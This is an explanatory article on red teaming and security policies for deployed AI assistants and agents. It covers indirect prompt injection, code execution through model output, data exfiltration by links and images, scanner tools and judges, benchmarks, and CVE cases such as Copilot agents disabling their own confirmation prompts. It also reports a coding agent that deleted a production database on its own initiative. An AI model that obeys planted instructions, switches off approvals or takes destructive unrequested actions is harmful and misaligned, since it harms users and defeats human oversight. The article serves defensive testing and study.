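# Automated Red Teaming and Security Policies Against Code Injection and Data Leakage in Deployed AI Systems

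## What can go wrong in a deployed AI system, and what a security policy is

A deployed AI system is a language model (a program that continues a text one token, or small piece of text, at a time) together with everything an organisation connects to it, including a system prompt of standing instructions, retrieved documents, tools, permissions and a user interface. When the model itself chooses and calls tools over several steps, the system is an agent. Deployed systems now answer customers, search company files and run code, and they read a lot of text written by strangers. An attacker who controls some of that text may be able to run code on the company's machines (code injection) or extract confidential data (data leakage). Organisations look for these weaknesses by automated red teaming, which means attacking their own system with software that generates the attacks, sends them and judges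 the results. They guard against such attacks with security policies, which are machine-enforced rules that set what the system may receive, output or do, and what happens when a rule is broken.

### One request, from ticket to reply

An imaginary online shop has a support assistant. The assistant reads tickets and email, queries the customer database in SQL (the standard database language), runs Python for calculations, and answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that a browser turns into headings, links and images.

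A customer writes that the shop charged her twice in October, and attaches a spreadsheet of her bank transactions. The shop's software combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions, her ticket and the earlier emails in the thread into one long text and passes it to the model. The model writes an SQL query for her orders, and the database runs it and returns the rows as more text. The model then writes a short Python script to compare the rows with the spreadsheet, and an interpreter runs it. Finally, the model writes a reply with a list of charges and a link to the refund page. The customer's browser displays the reply, and the shop's servers log the whole exchange.

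Nothing has gone wrong here, but almost every step gives an attacker something to work with.

| Step | Outside text that enters | What executes text | Where data can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket and thread reach the model | Whatever the customer, or anyone copied into the thread, wrote | Nothing yet | Nowhere yet |
| SQL query | Fields that customers once filled in, such as names and delivery notes | The database | Other customers' rows, into the text the model works from |
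| Python script | Cells of the spreadsheet | The Python interpreter | Any file or network address the interpreter can reach |
| Markdown reply | Nothing new | The browser | The reply itself, its links and its images |
| Log | Nothing new | The program that displays the log | Everyone who can open the log |

A stranger may have typed the delivery notes months ago, but they are easy to overlook because they come from the company's own database, which looks trustworthy.

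### Prompt injection, and why the model has no firm boundary

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it sits in content the model reads. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Prompt Injection* lists web pages, documents, emails and tickets as places where indirect injections can appear. At the shop, a direct attack comes from the customer, while an indirect one can come from someone who never opens the chat window, such as a supplier copied into the thread. Restricting the assistant to the customer's own records leaves her little to gain from a direct attack, but an indirect attacker gets the permissions of whoever the assistant is working for.

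SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has a cure. The attack works when a program pastes a visitor's words into a database command and the database runs some of those words as commands. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's words separately. The database settles the structure of the command before it fills the blank, so it treats the words as a value whatever they contain. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models allow no such cure because they don't separate instructions from data and only predict the next token from the text so far. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks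 into using them.

Developers of chat models label the system prompt, the user's message and the output of tools by wrapping them in special markers, and train the model to treat them differently. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well the model's internal activations reflect these labels. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which marker enclosed a passage. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, and found that the style of the text counted for more than its label. The classifier gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under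 the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text.

The same measure of confusion also correlated with the success of real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation doesn't mean that any planted sentence will work. In a separate test of 100 attacks, plain planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they reached 26%. Ye and colleagues suspect that the resistant models mostly recognise familiar attacks from training, which would fail when the wording is new.

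Could better training close the gap for good? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot come with a guarantee, for models that meet three conditions. Instructions and untrusted content pass through the same internal representation, nothing tamper-proof records where each piece came from, and the decisions about tools come out of that same computation. Suppose a detector must tell from one internal state whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, with both equally common. Its lowest possible error rate is

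½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of state look identical to 1 when they never overlap. At TV = 0.9 the best detector anyone could build is still wrong 5% of the time.

The strength of this result depends on how much the model's representations of instructions and outside text overlap. They certainly overlap for bare words, since a word like "please" starts out as the same list of numbers in an instruction and in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues assume that the deeper states, which take context into account, overlap too. Their main theorem also concerns a narrower property than immunity to prompt injection. The property requires only that encoding the same content differently never changes a decision about tools or refusals, so a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however it was encoded, would still satisfy it. The theorem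 is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises certainty from the model alone, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't apply where a separate program decides which tool calls go through.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends delimiters and role labels but says they do not form a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even a perfect boundary would not be enough, because hostile data can cause harm even when the model doesn't treat it as an instruction. For example, if a ticket quotes another customer's account number, the shop's assistant may open the wrong account without following anyone's instruction.

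### Code injection depends on what executes the text

Code injection happens when attacker-influenced text reaches a program that executes it. The shop's assistant sends text to three such programs, and each fails differently.

The model can write a harmful database query without obeying an attacker. If it copies a surname from a ticket into a query, and the surname contains a character that SQL reads as the end of a value, an exact copy is enough to change the query. Prompt injection and code injection are therefore separate failures, though they often occur together, as when an injected instruction causes the model to write the harmful query. Parameterised queries still protect commands that the shop's programmers wrote in advance. They do less when the model writes the whole query, because the model then determines its structure too. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial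 Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* advises against executing such SQL directly.

The Python interpreter is meant to run code that the model wrote, so the risk depends on what that code can reach. John Sotiropoulos co-leads the work on agents at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of security risks. His *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a case involving Auto-GPT, an open-source agent. During a routine task, the agent visited a web page that an attacker controlled, and text on the page led it to download and run a script. The script ran inside a container, which should have isolated it, but errors in the container's settings let it break out and run code on the host machine.

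If the shop's website turns the assistant's Markdown into a web page without checking it, the reader's browser can also run a script from the reply in the reader's session. This attack is called cross-site scripting. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares unchecked output to giving users indirect access to additional functionality, since a user's input can steer what the model writes. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP now also counts terminals and programming environments as executors of model output if they act on control characters in it.

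### Data leaks through more channels than the answer

Data leakage means confidential data reaching someone not entitled to it. The assistant can leak data visibly in its answer, as when it tells one customer about another's orders. A tool call can also carry data, in the body of an email or the arguments of a web request. A link can too, because a web address has room for extra text after the site's name. Images are worse than links because many programs fetch them automatically, so data packed into an image's address leaves as soon as the reply appears, without a click. Data can also leak less noticeably through logs. They may hold every customer's details in full, and often more people can open them than can open the database.

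One of Sotiropoulos's examples involves several of these stages. An attacker sends an organisation an email containing a hidden instruction. Later, an employee makes a routine request for an assistant to summarise the thread, and the assistant instead gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them outside the organisation.

Many leaks happen without an attacker. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* describes a company that points its document search at an over-shared drive, and the search then leaks files while working as designed. For deliberate theft, the guide cites the developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an agent is in danger when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The shop's assistant does all three in its normal work.

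### Flaws and wrong settings

A vulnerability is a flaw in the model or in code, such as a model's tendency to follow planted instructions or a program that inserts raw text into SQL queries. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting on a working component, such as an excessive permission, a server that anyone on the internet can reach, or a filter left switched off.

The shop's assistant only needs to read orders. If its database account can also change and delete them, that misconfiguration lets a successful injection destroy data when it would otherwise be a nuisance. OWASP calls this problem excessive agency, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives three main causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A document reader that can also delete files has excessive functionality, the shop's misconfigured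 account has excessive permissions, and an agent that takes irreversible steps without a person's approval has excessive autonomy. Such an agent can do harm even without an attacker. Sotiropoulos cites a coding agent that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. An administrator can withdraw a permission in an afternoon, but there is no patch for the model's tendency to get confused, and the shop probably rents the model from another company anyway. According to David C, the worst a prompt injection can do is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. The settings determine how much that is. HackerDNA, which sells security training, says the most common finding in real deployments is a tool whose account has far more access than the feature needs. This is a practitioner's impression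 and not a measured result, but it fits the reasoning above.

### Policies and tests in small numbers

A line in the system prompt that forbids large refunds is not a security policy, because it depends on the model to apply it and an attacker may get the model to ignore it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports OWASP's advice that the system prompt should never be the only control on what a system may do.

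AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of enforced rules for an agent much like the shop's, a retailer's customer service agent that can issue refunds. One rule permits refunds below $500, and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. A gateway, a service that every tool call passes through, checks each call against the rules. It always blocks a $600 refund, whatever the model has read. It allows a fraudulent $450 refund on a recent order, so the rules limit the loss from each call but don't detect the fraud. Rules can also contain mistakes. AWS shows one that grants a bulk discount when an order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so every order gets the discount.

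Other policies are filters, which inspect text and block, mask or flag it. Their basic drawback is that they wrongly stop some harmless items. The share of harmless items a filter stops is its false positive rate. If the shop receives 2,000 harmless customer emails a day, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% stops 20 of them.

Red teaming shows whether these protections work. Suppose the shop's security team builds a copy of the assistant with invented customers and prepares 20 scenarios, each with a forbidden outcome, such as another customer's address appearing in a reply. Software sends 10 attacks per scenario, and a judge (a program or a second model) decides which of the 200 attacks succeeded. If 10 succeeded, all in the same 4 scenarios, the attack success rate is 5% per attempt (10 of 200) and 20% per scenario (4 of 20). Both rates are correct, so a report that doesn't say which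 one it gives can mislead readers by a factor of four.

### Where OWASP places these failures

Most tools and vendors use the vocabulary of two OWASP lists. OWASP (2026) issued the third edition of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in August. OWASP (2025) had added a separate Top 10 for agents the previous December, with more than 100 contributors. The LLM list covers the model as a component of an application, while the agent list covers it as an actor with tools and memory. A system like the shop's assistant falls under both. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the names of the agent categories.

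| Failure | LLM list, 2026 | Agent list, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| Data leakage | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | No category of its own; a result of ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03 |
| Code injection | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution |
| Excessive permissions | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |

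The ranks should be read with some caution. Invicti reports that OWASP based three quarters of the 2026 ranking on a vote of practitioners and one quarter on 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight it hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it or victims never noticed. Improper output handling, which covers code injection, fell from fifth place to tenth even though OWASP widened its scope. HackerDNA attributes the fall to web developers already knowing how to fix the problem.

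### Four answers to what protects such a system

Practitioners disagree about where the shop should put its effort. Some would test the system by attacking it. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out eight phases for this, from planning to remediation, and the AI centre at NIST, the US standards institute, wants the attacks tailored to each new system. Security vendors would filter the system's text. Palo Alto Networks, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, offers to inspect retrieved data and tool descriptions for hijacking attempts, and Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, presents Akamai's case for catching attackers while they are still probing. AWS, David C and Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list, would restrict the system's actions and data flows. They assume, as Wilson put it when OWASP (2026) announced the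 new edition, that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled". Model developers train the model to rank the system prompt above the user and to treat tool output only as information, so that planted instructions carry no authority, but measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that models have not yet firmly internalized this ranking.

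## Testing for weaknesses with automated scanners

Deployed systems change often. In a single week, the shop's model supplier may release a new version, one developer may reword the system prompt, and another may add a tool that tracks parcels. Any of these changes can reopen a hole that the team had closed, even if nobody touched a security setting. People who put testing first argue that a company can keep up only by attacking its own system again after every change, and that software has to do it because people couldn't repeat thousands of attempts each week. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of this argument from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which maintains a free scanner called garak. NVIDIA compares garak to the vulnerability scanners that security teams run on ordinary software, says it covers far more scenarios than people could by hand, and uses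 it as a "highest-priority assessment of models before release".

Testing also catches mistakes in the other protections. The error in the AWS rule that gave every order a bulk discount is easy to miss when reading the rule, but a test order for three items reveals it immediately. Ordinary quality tests can't replace red teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends quality tests for measuring whether a system behaves as intended, and red teaming for finding out how it responds to hostile or unexpected input. The shop may know that its assistant answers nearly all refund questions correctly without knowing how it handles a ticket from a thief.

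The review that quotes NVIDIA also scores it at 0% for open-ended red teaming by outsiders, because a catalogue of known attacks doesn't reveal kinds of risk that nobody had considered. The review concerns dangers from the most advanced models, a more demanding case than a support assistant. But the same limit applies to the shop, because a scanner looks only for the kinds of weakness that its developers or the tester thought of.

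### How a scan works

The parts of garak correspond closely to the steps of a scan. The tester first connects the scanner to the target through a plugin called a generator. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the target can be anything from a bare model to a full application with its filters and tools. A scan of the bare model that the shop rents gives the tester little information about the shop's database or its refund tool. For this reason, Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins*, part of the documentation of another open-source tool, treats SQL injection tests as not applicable when the target is only a model.

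The tester then chooses probes. garak has more than 190 and runs all the active ones by default. They cover prompt injection, data leakage and attacks on downstream programs such as browsers, as well as non-security problems such as toxic language. Each probe is tagged with the risks it covers, so a tester can, for example, run only the probes in OWASP's prompt injection category.

Before garak sends an attack, plugins called buffs can alter it, for example by paraphrasing, translating or encoding it. A model that refuses a request in English may comply with the same request in another language. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* says defences that work in English often fail in languages with little training data, such as Swahili or Javanese, and recommends testing in those languages.

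garak sends each prompt five times by default, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing all five times. Detectors, which are garak's judges, check every reply for the failure that the probe was after. As garak's reference guide explains, each probe names the detectors that suit it, and a component called the harness runs the two together.

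The report gives one row per probe and detector. A row ending in 840/840 means all 840 replies looked acceptable, with five replies to each of 168 prompts at the default setting. If any reply was bad, garak marks the row FAIL and gives the failure rate, counted per attempt. It also writes a separate log of successful attacks, which is usually more useful to whoever has to repair the system.

### garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

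Microsoft's PyRIT and Promptfoo, which now belongs to OpenAI, follow the same steps but leave different parts of the work to the tester.

| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.18.0 | 1.2.1 | 0.125.1 (October 2026) |
| Source of attacks | More than 190 ready-made probes | Prompt datasets and attack strategies, which the tester can combine | 157 plugins that write attacks, many from a description of the application |
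| Name for variation | Buffs | Converters | Strategies |
| Name for judges | Detectors | Scorers | Graders |
| Best suited to | A broad first scan | Custom attacks over several steps | Testing a company's own rules |

Microsoft describes PyRIT as a set of components that testers can swap for others. Testers can chain converters, so one might rephrase a prompt and the next put the result into a Word document. Targets can also be things other than models, such as storage accounts. To test indirect injection, PyRIT can send the attack text to a storage account and then have the assistant read from it, much as a real attacker would plant text and wait. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists three ways to use the toolkit: a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface for exploring by hand, and a Python framework for custom work.

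Promptfoo asks the tester for a written purpose, which describes what the application does, who uses it, and which data it may and may not access. It uses this description to write attacks and grade the application's replies. A hospital's assistant therefore gets attacks about patient records, and the shop's gets attacks about orders. By default, Promptfoo uses a remote service to generate attacks, so the description has to leave the company, even though it would tell an attacker a fair amount about the system. A tester can force local generation, but Promptfoo warns that most models generally produce low-quality attacks this way.

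The three tools differ less than the table suggests. PyRIT includes a scenario based on garak's encoding attacks, garak now has probes that adapt to the target's replies, and Promptfoo can run published attack collections. Someone still has to configure each of them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that takes an objective in ordinary language, then assembles the attacks, runs them and writes the report. That would save time, but the tester still has to decide what counts as a failure.

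### Turning a company's rule into tests

Ready-made probes don't test for rules specific to one company, but testers can add these to Promptfoo as custom policies. Promptfoo's *Policy Plugin* gives an example that would suit the shop: "Do not disclose another customer's order, ticket, or profile data." The tester enters the rule, and a model writes requests that try to get the assistant to break it, using tactics such as urgency, ambiguity, appeals to authority and indirect questions. Promptfoo tests each rule separately and reports a result for each.

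The wording of the rule matters because the grader uses it too. Promptfoo advises naming the protected data, the boundary and any exceptions. "Respect customer privacy" gives the grader few criteria for judging a response. A better rule for the shop would forbid the assistant from revealing another customer's order, address or phone number, even to someone who claims to be a relative or a manager. The generator can then write attacks that make those claims, and the grader can count any resulting leak as a failure.

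For most targets, these tests are direct messages from a user, so they don't show whether an instruction planted in an email would make the assistant break the same rule. Promptfoo has separate plugins for indirect injection. The grader also passes refusals, deflections and irrelevant answers unless the rule requires a response, so an assistant that gave an irrelevant answer to every ticket would get a perfect score.

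*Policy-Driven Agentic Red Teaming*, from the software company Red Hat, describes a prototype that covers both gaps. The prototype starts from a risk card, a structured description of a risk and the policies it would violate. In the published example, the risk is an agent leaking employee data. The prototype first checks whether the agent or the surrounding infrastructure should prevent the problem, and continues only if it is the agent. A model then writes a realistic task, a small set of tools and some invented records. In the example, the task is to summarize performance reviews for the engineering department, and the records include salaries and social security numbers.

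Next, the agent does the task with nothing planted. In this run, it made seven tool calls and emailed the human resources office only the names, roles and ratings that the task needed. This clean run shows which records the agent reads, and the prototype plants its attacks only in those records. An attack in a record that the agent never opens would always fail and make the agent look safer than it is.

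Red Hat tried two attacks on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 14B. One spread a false instruction over three employee records, and the other put everything in a single record and told the agent to act after finishing its review. Both times the agent completed its task, passed all five usefulness checks, and emailed every engineer's salary and social security number to the attacker. It passed only one of eight security checks, the check for unexpected tools, because it had used the same email tool in the run without an attack. Only the recipient and the contents were different. A monitor that watches tool names would have missed the theft, but restricting email to approved recipients would have stopped it.

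All seven failures are about the same email, so the score of one in eight makes the result look worse than it is. One scenario on one small model also can't show how often such attacks succeed elsewhere. The method is more valuable than the score because the clean run gives each test a baseline and the usefulness checks prevent an agent from passing by doing nothing.

### Judges and their errors

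Every success rate depends on a judge that decides whether each attack worked. The simplest kind searches the reply for a string or pattern, such as a phrase typical of refusals. A program can instead check the state of the system, for example whether an email was sent and to whom. When success depends on meaning, testers often use a second model to judge the exchange.

A string search is fast and always gives the same result for the same response, but it can mistake a refusal in unusual words for a successful attack. Model judges handle unusual wording better, though their verdicts depend on their instructions. Both can mistake an attempted attack for a successful one. If a tool repeats an attacker's database command in an error message, the command appears in the output even though it never ran. In *Securing the AI Agent*, a report on Tencent's open-source scanner AI-Infra-Guard, Yang,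 Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore tell their judge to look for evidence only in the response. An attempted SQL injection doesn't count as a finding unless the response shows that it worked, for example by including the database's contents.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran 25 categories of garak attacks against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They labeled the replies once with garak's default judges, which are mostly string and pattern rules, and once with a model, Grok-4.1. The two sets of labels disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six. The success rates from two judges can differ by as much as the share of replies they disagree on, so in those six categories the reported rate could depend mostly on the judge.

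Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, to find out which judge was right, and instructed it to break each decision into several checks. The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-5.2.

| Attack category | garak's default judge | Grok-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to support false claims | 2% | 94% |
| Malware generation | 21% | 95% |
| Prompt injection | 80% | 91% |
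| Replaying training text | 88% | 79% |
| All 22 disputed categories | 72% | 89% |

The default judge was better at recognising replayed text, probably because it checks for the exact words. Replacing every default judge added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, which was about $15, but replacing only the worst few added 15 cents and raised overall accuracy from 72% to 82%.

These accuracies measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which may share some of Grok's mistakes. The paper's first author annotated 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. The experiment used garak 0.13.2, which is several releases old, and some of its detectors may have improved since. Even so, comparing success rates from two scans requires checking that the judges were the same.

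Judge errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. In 1,000 attempts with 10 real successes, it flags 9 of them along with about 50 failures. The reported success rate is then 5.9% when the true rate is 1%, and about five out of six flagged attempts are false alarms. Developers tend to stop reading the reports after a few like this.

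The remedy is to define a successful attack as something a program can check. For data leakage, the tester plants a marker, a random string that appears only in a fake confidential record. If the marker turns up in a reply, a link or an outgoing email, the data has leaked. The check can miss a leak if the model translates, encodes or summarises the record, so a missing marker doesn't prove that nothing leaked. For actions, the program checks the record of tool calls instead of the assistant's reply, because an assistant may say that it has sent a refund without calling the refund tool, or send one without mentioning it.

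A model judge also reads text that an attacker may have written, which could include an instruction to drop a finding. Yang and colleagues tell their models to treat such text as data, and their software prevents tool results from adding tasks or ending the scan. Telling the models to do this would be a weak defence on its own, for the same reason that system prompts are.

### AgentDojo, a fixed benchmark

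Results from scans built around one company's rules are hard to compare with anyone else's, so researchers comparing models or defences use a fixed benchmark. The standard one for prompt injection against agents is AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich. Debenedetti and colleagues released it in 2024 with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting also has injection tasks, which are actions an attacker would want, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The bank's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 test cases, and the four settings together had 629 in the original release.

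In each case, the attacker's text is in something the agent reads while doing the user's task, such as an email or a file. Programs check the state of the simulated setting afterward, such as whether the money was transferred. AgentDojo reports three rates: how often the agent completes user tasks without an attack, how often it completes them under attack, and how often the attacker's task succeeds, measured per test case. An agent that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would also complete no user tasks.

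A shared benchmark makes a claim about a new defence easy to check, but it becomes less useful over time. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) dates AgentDojo's latest release to October 2025, so developers have had more than a year to tune their systems against it. AgentDojo's settings also differ from the shop's, so a low attack success rate in its simulated bank doesn't show whether the shop's own delivery notes can carry an attack into the assistant.

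*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) searches for harmless requests that lead an agent to attacks assumed to be already hidden in its sources, whereas most red teaming writes the attacks. It first lists the agent's tools and sources. One model then writes requests, such as asking the agent to check recent unread email, and a second model examines what the agent read and did. The next round builds on the requests that came closest. When PI-Hunter finds a planted instruction, it temporarily blocks that route so the search moves elsewhere. On AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, it exposed more distinct routes than other automated methods, and it still found hidden instructions with several defences switched on. For the shop, the result would be a list of the places where outside text gets in, which is more useful for repairs than a single percentage.

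### Scanning the configuration

Yang and colleagues argue that each layer of a system needs its own kind of evidence, and that a tester should use whichever method can supply it with the fewest resources. Talking to the assistant would not reveal that the server running the model is open to the internet, but a web request can. Finding a flaw in a tool's code requires reading the code, and measuring how often attacks on a model succeed requires many attempts. AI-Infra-Guard has a module for each of these three tests.

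To identify AI software on a server, AI-Infra-Guard requests certain pages and compares the responses with known fingerprints, such as a page title or icon. It then tries to read the software's version number and looks for published vulnerabilities that affect that version. In June 2026 the tool had 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 components, and AppSecSanta counts 1,888 rules for 130 components in release 4.5.0.

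The strongest findings come from requests that retrieve something sensitive, such as a configuration file with a working password format. Others rely on the version number alone, and 87 of the June rules need only the name of the software. AI-Infra-Guard also reports a vulnerability when it can't read the version, since its developers would rather raise a false alarm than miss a flaw. Their claim of almost no false positives therefore fits the findings backed by retrieved data much better than the rest.

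Version checks can also miss flaws. AI-Infra-Guard treats software labelled "latest" as newer than any numbered version. If the shop installed a component with that label a year ago and never updated it, the scan would miss every flaw that later versions fixed.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server announces each tool's name, description and inputs. The model treats the description as trusted text, so a malicious server can hide instructions in it. The server can also have ordinary software flaws, such as accepting calls from anyone or passing their contents to a command line. AI-Infra-Guard gives a model the server's source code and ten descriptions of flaws to look for, including missing authentication and command injection. Much of each description covers what not to report, because the model's main fault as an auditor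 is reporting too much. When the source code isn't available, the scanner calls the live server and examines the responses. In September 2025, Tencent reported that scans of thousands of MCP projects had found more than 4,000 risks and coding flaws.

Excessive permissions are harder to detect automatically because a scanner has to compare each permission with the system's purpose. AI-Infra-Guard attempts this comparison for skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent. A model reads the package and compares the package's stated function with what its code does and which files it opens.

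Yang and colleagues tested the skill scanner on their own benchmark of 5,520 cases. With the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6, it caught 99.7% of the bad skills and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.5, it wrongly flagged 18.7% of the harmless ones. The published rates imply that about 70% of the benchmark's cases are bad, so a larger share of the scanner's flags are correct than would be in a marketplace where bad skills are rarer. In a marketplace with 50 bad skills among 1,000, the top-ranked version would flag about 50 bad skills and 63 harmless ones, which is still few enough for a person to check.

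A scanner also has to be configured securely. AI-Infra-Guard looks for publicly exposed servers that lack authentication, but its own web platform has no authentication, and Agent Security Index warns users not to put it on the public internet.

### A scan of the shop's assistant

Suppose the shop's assistant must never reveal one customer's order to another. The team sets up a copy of the assistant with two invented customers, Anna and Ben, and puts a random marker in the delivery note on Ben's order. Every test runs in Anna's session. A configuration scan finds no exposed servers or outdated components, and a clean run confirms that the assistant can answer an ordinary question about Anna's order.

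The team then uses the rule to generate 12 direct requests in which Anna claims to be Ben's wife, his courier or a shop manager. It adds 8 indirect attacks that plant instructions in the spreadsheet Anna attaches. The scanner sends each of the 20 attacks five times and records the replies and the database queries.

A model judge flags six of the 100 replies. Three contain the marker, so they are certain leaks. The other three are polite refusals that mention Ben by name, which the judge mistook for disclosures. The query log, which the judge couldn't see, shows that in four more attempts the assistant fetched Ben's order and then declined to discuss it. The success rate per attempt is 3% if only leaks in the reply count, and 7% if fetching the record counts. All seven cases come from two requests, both with the courier story, so the rate per attack is 10%. The team decides that fetching the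 record is already a failure, since only the assistant's judgment could then keep the order out of the reply.

The scan is part of the shop's build pipeline, the series of automatic checks that every software change must pass before release. A short script reads the results and returns an error if any query in Anna's session fetched Ben's order, and the pipeline then blocks the release. Common tools support this use. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* recommends its single-command version for pipelines, and NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* lists an option for setting the evaluation threshold. Promptfoo can label each run with the version of the code, which helps a team trace a new failure to the change that caused it. A limit of zero makes sense for the query check because it takes no judgment to tell whether a record was fetched. The team sends the model judge's flags to a person, because blocking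 every flagged reply would have stopped the release over the three refusals too.

The developers restrict the assistant's database account to the logged-in customer's orders, because telling the assistant to be wary of couriers would probably not stop an attacker with a different story. On the next run, the assistant never returns Ben's order. The two courier requests stay in the pipeline as permanent tests. Promptfoo's *Intent (Custom Prompts) Plugin* accepts such known attacks word for word, and its retry strategy automatically adds earlier failures to later scans. The team runs each test 30 times per build, because an attack that works one time in ten would then go unnoticed only 4% of the time.

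## Filtering text for injected instructions and code

Restricting the database account solved the shop's courier problem, but the assistant still reads strangers' text and writes SQL, Python and Markdown. A filter can check tickets, delivery notes and spreadsheets for planted instructions before the model reads them. It can also check the model's output for code that would do harm in the database, the interpreter or the browser.

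### How model output came to run as code

The following flaws all have entries in CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number.

| Software | CVE number | What executed the text | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | CVE-2023-29374 | Python's exec function | Releases after 0.0.131 |
| Vanna | CVE-2024-5565 | Python's exec function | No fix listed |
| GitHub Copilot | CVE-2025-53773 | The developer's terminal | Visual Studio 2022, 17.14.12 |
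| Semantic Kernel | CVE-2026-26030 | Python's eval function | 1.39.4 |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-27966 | A Python tool | 1.8.0 |

LangChain is a library for building applications with language models. Its early calculator component had the model write Python for a maths question and then ran the result with exec, which executes any code it receives. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), a prompt injection could therefore run arbitrary code. Later that year, OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023) recorded another flaw in LangChain, through its use of numexpr, an arithmetic library whose evaluate function can also run other code.

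Vanna turns questions into SQL queries and draws charts of the results. Its language model also wrote the Python code for each chart, and Vanna passed this code to exec, as the security company JFrog explains in *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024). JFrog had expected the SQL to be the dangerous part. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to safer configuration, but GitLab's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) still listed no solution in May 2026.

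In GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, the dangerous output was an edit to a settings file. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how the agent could edit project files without approval, including the file that controlled when it needed approval. An instruction planted in source code or on a web page could get it to turn off all confirmations and then run commands on the developer's machine. The editor showed each edit with buttons to keep or undo it, but GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the change was already on disk by then, so the "keep" button did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025, and GCVE, a public vulnerability database, classes it as command injection. GitHub also stopped the agent from editing files outside the open project and began adding a mandatory confirmation for sensitive files.

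Microsoft (2026) found the Semantic Kernel flaw in its own framework for building agents, and its researchers built a hotel finder to demonstrate it. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with the city's name, and the tool inserted that name into a line of Python and ran the line. The framework's developers had foreseen the danger, so they rejected code that contained any name on a list of dangerous ones and removed Python's built-in functions from the environment where the code ran. The researchers got past both protections and started a program on the host machine with a single prompt.

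Semantic Kernel's fix was to list what is allowed instead of only what is forbidden. It now permits only approved functions, one variable name, and certain constructs, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and it still blocks some dangerous attributes. Semgrep, which makes a widely used code checker, similarly warns developers of ordinary software not to try to make exec safe by removing the built-in functions.

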